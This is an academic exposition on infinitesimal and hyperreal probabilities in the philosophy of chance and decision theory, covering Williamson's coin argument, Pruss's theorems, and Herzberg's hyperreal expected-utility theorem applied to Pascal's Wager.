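Herzberg's defence of densities does not require any change to the history. Suppose that the world contains a single chance event, an atom that decays after exactly 2 years. A theory with decay rate r per year has the density r e^(−rt) at time t, so at t = 2 the densities are:

- rate 0.5: 0.5 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184
- rate 2: 2 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.037

Both theories have zero fit, but the likelihood is about five times higher for the rate of 0.5. That rate maximizes the likelihood of a single decay at 2 years. If we divide time into equal infinitesimal steps, the chance of decay in the step that contains t = 2 is also about five times larger on the theory with the lower rate.

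The common measure here is the length of time intervals. Switching from years to months divides both densities by 12 and leaves their ratio unchanged. Gonçalves and Franklin (2019), in *On the definition of likelihood function*, prove a more general result. If two measures can each serve as the common measure for all the theories in a family, one can choose the densities so that changing the measure multiplies every theory's likelihood by the same factor, except on a set of outcomes to which every theory gives probability zero.

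The words "one can choose" matter because probabilities do not determine a density at every point. We could raise the second theory's density to 100 at t = 2 only, without changing the probability of any interval, and that theory would then have the higher likelihood at t = 2. Requiring densities to be continuous rules this out, and Herzberg devotes an appendix to well-defined continuous versions. Gonçalves and Franklin explain that continuity is more than a convenience, because a continuous density's value at a point is the limit of a surrounding region's probability divided by its size as the region shrinks. The density at t = 2 therefore reflects the chance of decay in short intervals around that time. For the interval of 0.01 years centred on t = 2, this chance is about 0.00184 under the first theory and 0.00037 under the second.

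Densities can also rank theories of whole processes. Gonçalves and Franklin include Poisson processes, which model events scattered randomly over time, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. If a counter clicks 10 times in 5 hours, the likelihood of a rate of 2 per hour is 2¹⁰ × e⁻⁵ ≈ 6.9 times that of a rate of 1 per hour.

Elga's proof that no single probability measure can serve as a common measure for every Bernoulli law on infinite sequences still stands. Lewis might reply that his competition includes only systems that someone can state. A language with a countable vocabulary has only countably many finite statements, so a weighted average of the Bernoulli laws it can express would provide a common measure. But the densities relative to that measure would not be continuous. Histories count as close if they agree on a long initial stretch, and any such stretch can continue with any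 limiting frequency. The density of the chance-1/10 law would have to be positive on histories with a frequency of 1/10 and zero on histories with the frequencies of its rivals, so it would be discontinuous everywhere. Without continuity, we could change the density at the actual history alone.

The same difficulty arises with infinitely many atoms, where the average decay time takes the place of the frequency of heads. One could combine densities with hyperfinite histories. If the average decay time approaches 2 years, the product of the densities for N atoms favours a rate of 0.5 over a rate of 2 by a factor of about e^(1.61N). This restores the ranking but again depends on replacing the original history with a hyperfinite one.

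## Infinitesimal probabilities in decision theory

Elga and Herzberg disagree about chances and laws, but their dispute bears on decision theory through Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which known chances should guide credences (degrees of belief). Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's credence in it and adding up the results. If an agent knows that an outcome has chance zero, her credence in it should be zero too, so the outcome drops out of the sum. An outcome whose chance is infinitesimal stays in the sum and may affect what she should do.

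### Why credences might have to be regular

Weak dominance is one reason for wanting regular credences. An option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Choosing the dominated option seems irrational, but expected utility can fail to rule it out. Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, considers infinitely many equally probable states and a gamble that pays a million dollars if any of a thousand of them occurs. Each state has probability zero, so the gamble has an expected value of zero, the same as winning nothing. Yet the gamble weakly dominates winning nothing and, as Vallentyne remarks, is surely more desirable. If there are instead N equally probable states, with N infinite, the gamble has an expected value of 10⁹/N dollars, which is infinitesimal but greater than zero.

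Regularity also helps with learning. The usual definition of the probability of A given B divides the probability of both by the probability of B, so the result is undefined when B has probability zero. Suppose someone learns that a fair spinner stopped at either 90 or 270 degrees. She should presumably give each angle a credence of 1/2, but with real-valued probabilities the calculation is 0/0. If each angle has the same infinitesimal probability δ, the calculation is δ/(2δ) = 1/2. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, count this among the advantages of regularity.

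Vallentyne gets these results another way, by keeping standard probabilities and adding principles for comparing options. One can also treat conditional probability as basic, using a function like the one in Elga's proof, which is defined even for conditions of probability zero. Regular credences are attractive because they let the ordinary rules for expected utility and conditional probability cover these cases without additions.

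### Williamson's coin

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and the tosses are independent. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss after the first lands heads.
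2. A occurs exactly when the first toss lands heads and B occurs, so P(A) = ½P(B).
3. A and B are both endless runs of heads at one-second intervals. They differ only in that B's run starts a second later, so P(A) = P(B).
4. Therefore P(A) = ½P(A), and the only solution is P(A) = 0.

Since A is possible, P is not regular. The algebra is the same for hyperreal numbers as for real ones, so allowing infinitesimal probabilities does not avoid this result. Williamson also gave a version with a second fair coin, whose first toss coincides with the first coin's second toss. An endless run of heads on the second coin should be as probable as A, because the starting time does not affect the probability. It should also be as probable as B, because the tosses in the two runs happen at the same times.

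Bascelli and colleagues use the hyperfinite model to argue against step 3. With N tosses, B's run is one toss shorter than A's, so A has probability 2⁻ᴺ and B has 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾, as step 2 requires. By transfer, no internal function can match N tosses one to one with N − 1 tosses, just as no function can match ten tosses one to one with nine. They also doubt that a vast number of tosses is best modelled as a series in time, since the tosses might all happen at once.

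Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects step 3 without changing the length of the sequence. Only one possible sequence makes A true, but two make B true, because the first toss can land either way. Howson therefore sees no need for an internal model to refute Williamson. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2017), he had concluded that regularity can be kept and that a standard property of Bernoulli processes fails instead, namely that shifting an event along the sequence leaves its probability unchanged.

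Parker replies to Howson, and to a similar objection by Vieri Benci and colleagues, that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets of sequences that represent them. We can describe B as "all heads, or tails followed by all heads", but we can also describe winning the lottery as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna". The first toss is as irrelevant to B as lunch is to the lottery. Parker supports step 3 with the premises that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places and that these laws, together with local qualitative circumstances, determine chances. If both are true, starting a second later cannot change the chance of a run of heads. The Principal Principle extends the conclusion to credences. Parker (2021), in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*, finds a similar assumption in Williamson's remarks.

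This is a good answer to Howson, but it does not refute the hyperfinite reply. If B's run has one toss fewer than A's, the two events are not physically alike and Parker's principle does not apply to them. The weakness of that reply is again that it changes the example, because, as Bottazzi and Katz accept, no hyperfinite set can represent Williamson's sequence as he describes it. Williamson stipulates an endless sequence, and although this may be only an idealisation of actual coin tossing, anyone who thinks such a sequence is possible has to give up either regularity or one of Parker's premises.

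Parker also discusses an argument that does not need endless time. It uses an infinite sequence of points on a circle, each one radian further round than the last. No point appears twice, because a full turn is an irrational number of radians. Rotating the set by one radian gives the same set without its first point. If rotation leaves probabilities unchanged, the first point must have probability zero. Parker concedes that no standard physical principle guarantees that a perfectly symmetric spin is possible, so a defender of regularity can deny that it is. Bottazzi and Katz prove that no hyperfinite model of a spinner has this symmetry under rotation by every real angle, although some have it under rotation by every rational fraction of a turn.

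### When the exact infinitesimal matters

On the hyperfinite model, A and B differ in probability by a factor of two. Whether this difference should affect a choice depends on the prizes. Take a ticket that pays out if A occurs, and measure prizes in units of utility:

- **A prize of 100:** the ticket is worth 100 × 2⁻ᴺ, which is less than any positive real number. It can break a tie, since a sure 5 plus the ticket is better than a sure 5, but it can never outweigh a real difference. Doubling the probability does not change this.
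- **A prize of 2ᴺ:** the ticket is worth exactly 1, so a sure 1.5 is better. If the ticket pays out on B instead, the probability doubles, the ticket is worth 2, and it is better than the sure 1.5.

The ratio between two infinitesimals can also matter when the prizes are ordinary. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if the tosses follow a sequence u, and another pays 150 if they follow a different sequence v. The internal Bernoulli law for a fair coin gives u and v the same probability, so the second ticket is better. But a regular function of the kind in Elga's Corollary 1 can make u infinitely more probable than v while still approximating the fair-coin law, and then the first ticket is better. An agent whose credences follow the chances therefore can't choose between these tickets knowing only that the chance function approximates the fair-coin law.

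### Pruss's theorems and the appeal to internality

Alexander Pruss's charge that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined rests on two theorems, which Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, Transfer, and Infinitesimal Modeling of Infinite Processes*, restate and dispute. The first takes a hyperreal probability function P and multiplies the infinitesimal part of every probability by a positive real number α:

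P_α(A) = st(P(A)) + α[P(A) − st(P(A))].

Here st(x), the standard part of x, is the real number nearest to x. With α = 2, a probability of 1/2 + δ becomes 1/2 + 2δ, and a probability of δ becomes 2δ. The result is still a finitely additive probability function that approximates P, and it is regular if P is.

For options with finitely many outcomes and real-valued utilities, P_α also gives the same ranking as P, because each option's expected utility keeps its real part and has its infinitesimal part multiplied by α. An agent with such utilities would therefore make the same choices with P as with P_α.

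The result does not extend to infinite utilities. With α = 2, the ticket that pays 2ᴺ if A occurs is worth 2 instead of 1, which reverses the choice between the ticket and a sure 1.5. The theorem therefore poses a limited problem for decision theory. The choice of α makes no difference to what the agent should do in cases where the theorem applies. If α does affect her choices, one could in principle infer from her preferences which function she is using, though not which one she ought to use.

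The second theorem concerns probability functions that satisfy an axiom of Benci and colleagues, which makes the probability of an event a kind of limit of its probabilities conditional on finite sets of outcomes. Pruss takes a map φ from the hyperreals onto themselves that preserves sums and products and leaves the real numbers fixed but moves some other hyperreals, and applies it to every probability. The new function satisfies the same axiom and gives the same ranking of events, and of options with real-valued utilities, as the original. If some utilities are infinite, the ranking of options may change unless one applies φ to the utilities as well.

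Bottazzi and Katz reply that if P is internal, all the rival functions are external. Their proof of the first theorem uses a hyperfinite set of outcomes, each with an infinitesimal probability. By transfer, the probabilities that an internal function gives to the individual outcomes must sum to 1. Under P_α they sum to α, so P_α is internal only if α = 1. This failure also matters for decisions. Suppose there are 2ᴺ tickets, one for each sequence of N tosses, and each ticket pays 1 if its sequence occurs. Together they are certain to pay exactly 1, but with α = 2 their separate values add up to 2.

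To prove the second theorem, suppose φ is internal and moves some whole number (in the extended sense). Then there is a least such number, k. Since φ fixes k − 1 and 1 and preserves sums, φ(k) = φ(k − 1) + φ(1) = k, a contradiction. Bottazzi and Katz conclude that once a hyperfinite set of outcomes is chosen, only one internal function gives every outcome the same probability. This conclusion depends on uniformity, because the mixtures described earlier show that internal functions can also be rigged.

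The choice of hyperfinite set remains a problem because it affects expected values. A prize of 2ᴺ for all heads has an expected value of 1 with N tosses, but 1/2 with N + 1. Pruss's example of two spinners raises the same problem. One spinner stops at a random angle. The second also stops at a random angle, which someone then doubles. A final angle of 100 degrees can come from 50 or 230 degrees, so each final angle seems twice as probable on the second spinner, even though both processes are uniform.

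Bottazzi and Katz give the first spinner 2n equally spaced stopping positions, with n infinite. They give the second spinner 4n positions before the doubling, so each final position has probability 2/(4n) = 1/(2n), the same as on the first. The probabilities match because the second spinner starts with twice as many positions. If both started with 2n, doubling would leave the second with n possible results, each with probability 1/n. Uniformity alone therefore does not determine the infinitesimal probability of each position.

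Bottazzi and Katz (2025) show that the usual hypotheses about a fair spinner do not fix a unique hyperreal model. These hypotheses are regularity, a probability for every set of outcomes, equal probability for internal sets with equally many points, and agreement with the standard probabilities up to an infinitesimal. The usual hypotheses for real-valued models, including symmetry under all rotations, do not fix a unique model either, because given the axiom of choice, one can extend Lebesgue measure (which generalizes length) to further sets in more than one way. Bottazzi and Katz infer that non-uniqueness is no reason to prefer real-valued models.

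The two cases are less alike for someone choosing between bets. The extensions of Lebesgue measure agree on every interval and every single point, and differ only on sets whose ordinary length is undefined. Hyperreal models can disagree about the probability of a single point, which is an easy event to describe and bet on. As the prize example shows, this disagreement affects choices between a bet and a sure real amount only when some utilities are infinite.

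### Herzberg's expected-utility theorem

An agent may not be able to coherently have infinite utilities. The classical justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives real-valued utilities from conditions on preferences. One of these conditions, continuity, excludes infinite utilities. Suppose that three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and I, where I is infinite. Continuity requires some lottery between the first and the third to be worse than a sure 1, but any positive real chance of I is worth more than 1. Edward McClennen used this conflict to argue that Pascal's Wager, which relies on an infinite reward, has no support from decision theory.

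Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, answers with a hyperreal version of the theorem. It concerns lotteries over finitely many outcomes, with hyperreal probabilities, and has four axioms:

1. **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
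3. **Infinitesimal continuity:** if y is better than x and z is better than y, then some lottery between x and z is worse than y and another is better than y. The probabilities in these lotteries may be infinitesimally close to 0 or 1.
4. **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.

If an internal preference relation satisfies these axioms, there are hyperreal utilities for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The weaker continuity axiom allows infinite utilities. In the example, a chance of 1/(2I) of getting I is worth 1/2, which is less than 1.

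The theorem requires internal preferences because Herzberg derives it from the classical theorem by transfer, and the transferred statement covers only internal relations. He considers this a mild restriction and offers a more accessible substitute, that the preferences be definable using standard functions and hyperreal constants. However, the restriction excludes some natural preferences. An agent who ignores every infinitesimal difference in expected utility has external preferences, because the set of infinitesimals is external. She also violates independence, since she prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0 but is indifferent between two otherwise identical lotteries when one gives an infinitesimal chance of 1 and the other gives the same chance of 0.

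### Pascal's Wager

Herzberg applies the theorem to a choice between wagering for and against the Christian God, where I is infinite and the other utilities are finite:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | I | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₃ | f₄ |

A well-known objection, which Alan Hájek has pressed, concerns mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God. If the reward is the ordinary symbol ∞, half of it is still ∞, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. With a hyperreal reward, half of I is less than I. Let p be the probability that God exists and q the probability that the mixed strategy ends in a wager for God. Wagering outright is then better by

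p(1 − q)(I − f₃) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(f₂ − f₄).

If neither p nor 1 − q is infinitesimal or zero, the first term is positive and infinite, while the second is finite. The mixed strategy is therefore worth infinitely less than wagering outright, whatever the three finite utilities are.

Hájek also objects that choosing any particular infinite hyperreal for I would be arbitrary. Herzberg replies that all utilities of this kind are arbitrary up to a change of scale and zero point. This is only partly convincing, because a change of scale multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor. If the utilities 0 and 1 stay fixed, an agent with I = 2ᴺ and one with I = 2ᴺ⁺¹ have different preferences, since only the second prefers a 2⁻ᴺ chance of I to a sure 1.5. Herzberg adds that the wagerer can know that the reward is infinite without knowing its exact size. This point is more persuasive when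 p is an ordinary probability, because the argument for wagering then works for every infinite I.

Hájek reads Pascal as holding that nothing finite can improve on salvation, so that I + 1 = I. No infinite hyperreal has this property, so Herzberg also constructs a set of utilities consisting of the real numbers and the multiples qI, where 0 < q ≤ 1. Adding a real number to qI makes no difference, but half of I is still less than I. His representation theorem for this set requires the wagerer to be indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation. One version also assumes ordinary continuity. The classical theorem then already represents her preferences with real-valued utilities, such as 1 for salvation and 0 for everything else, so her preferences do not show that she values salvation infinitely.

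Infinitesimal probabilities have a limited role in Herzberg's treatment of the Wager. The completeness axiom requires the wagerer to have preferences between lotteries with infinitesimal chances, but Herzberg assumes that the wagerer's own probability p for God's existence is not infinitesimal. Without this assumption, the argument would depend on the exact sizes of p and I. Suppose p = 2⁻ᴺ, I = 2ᴺ, and a life without religious duties is worth 1.5 if God does not exist, while f₂ and f₃ are 0. Wagering for God is then worth 1 and wagering against is worth almost exactly 1.5, so she should wager against. If p is twice as large, wagering for God is worth 2 and she should wager for.
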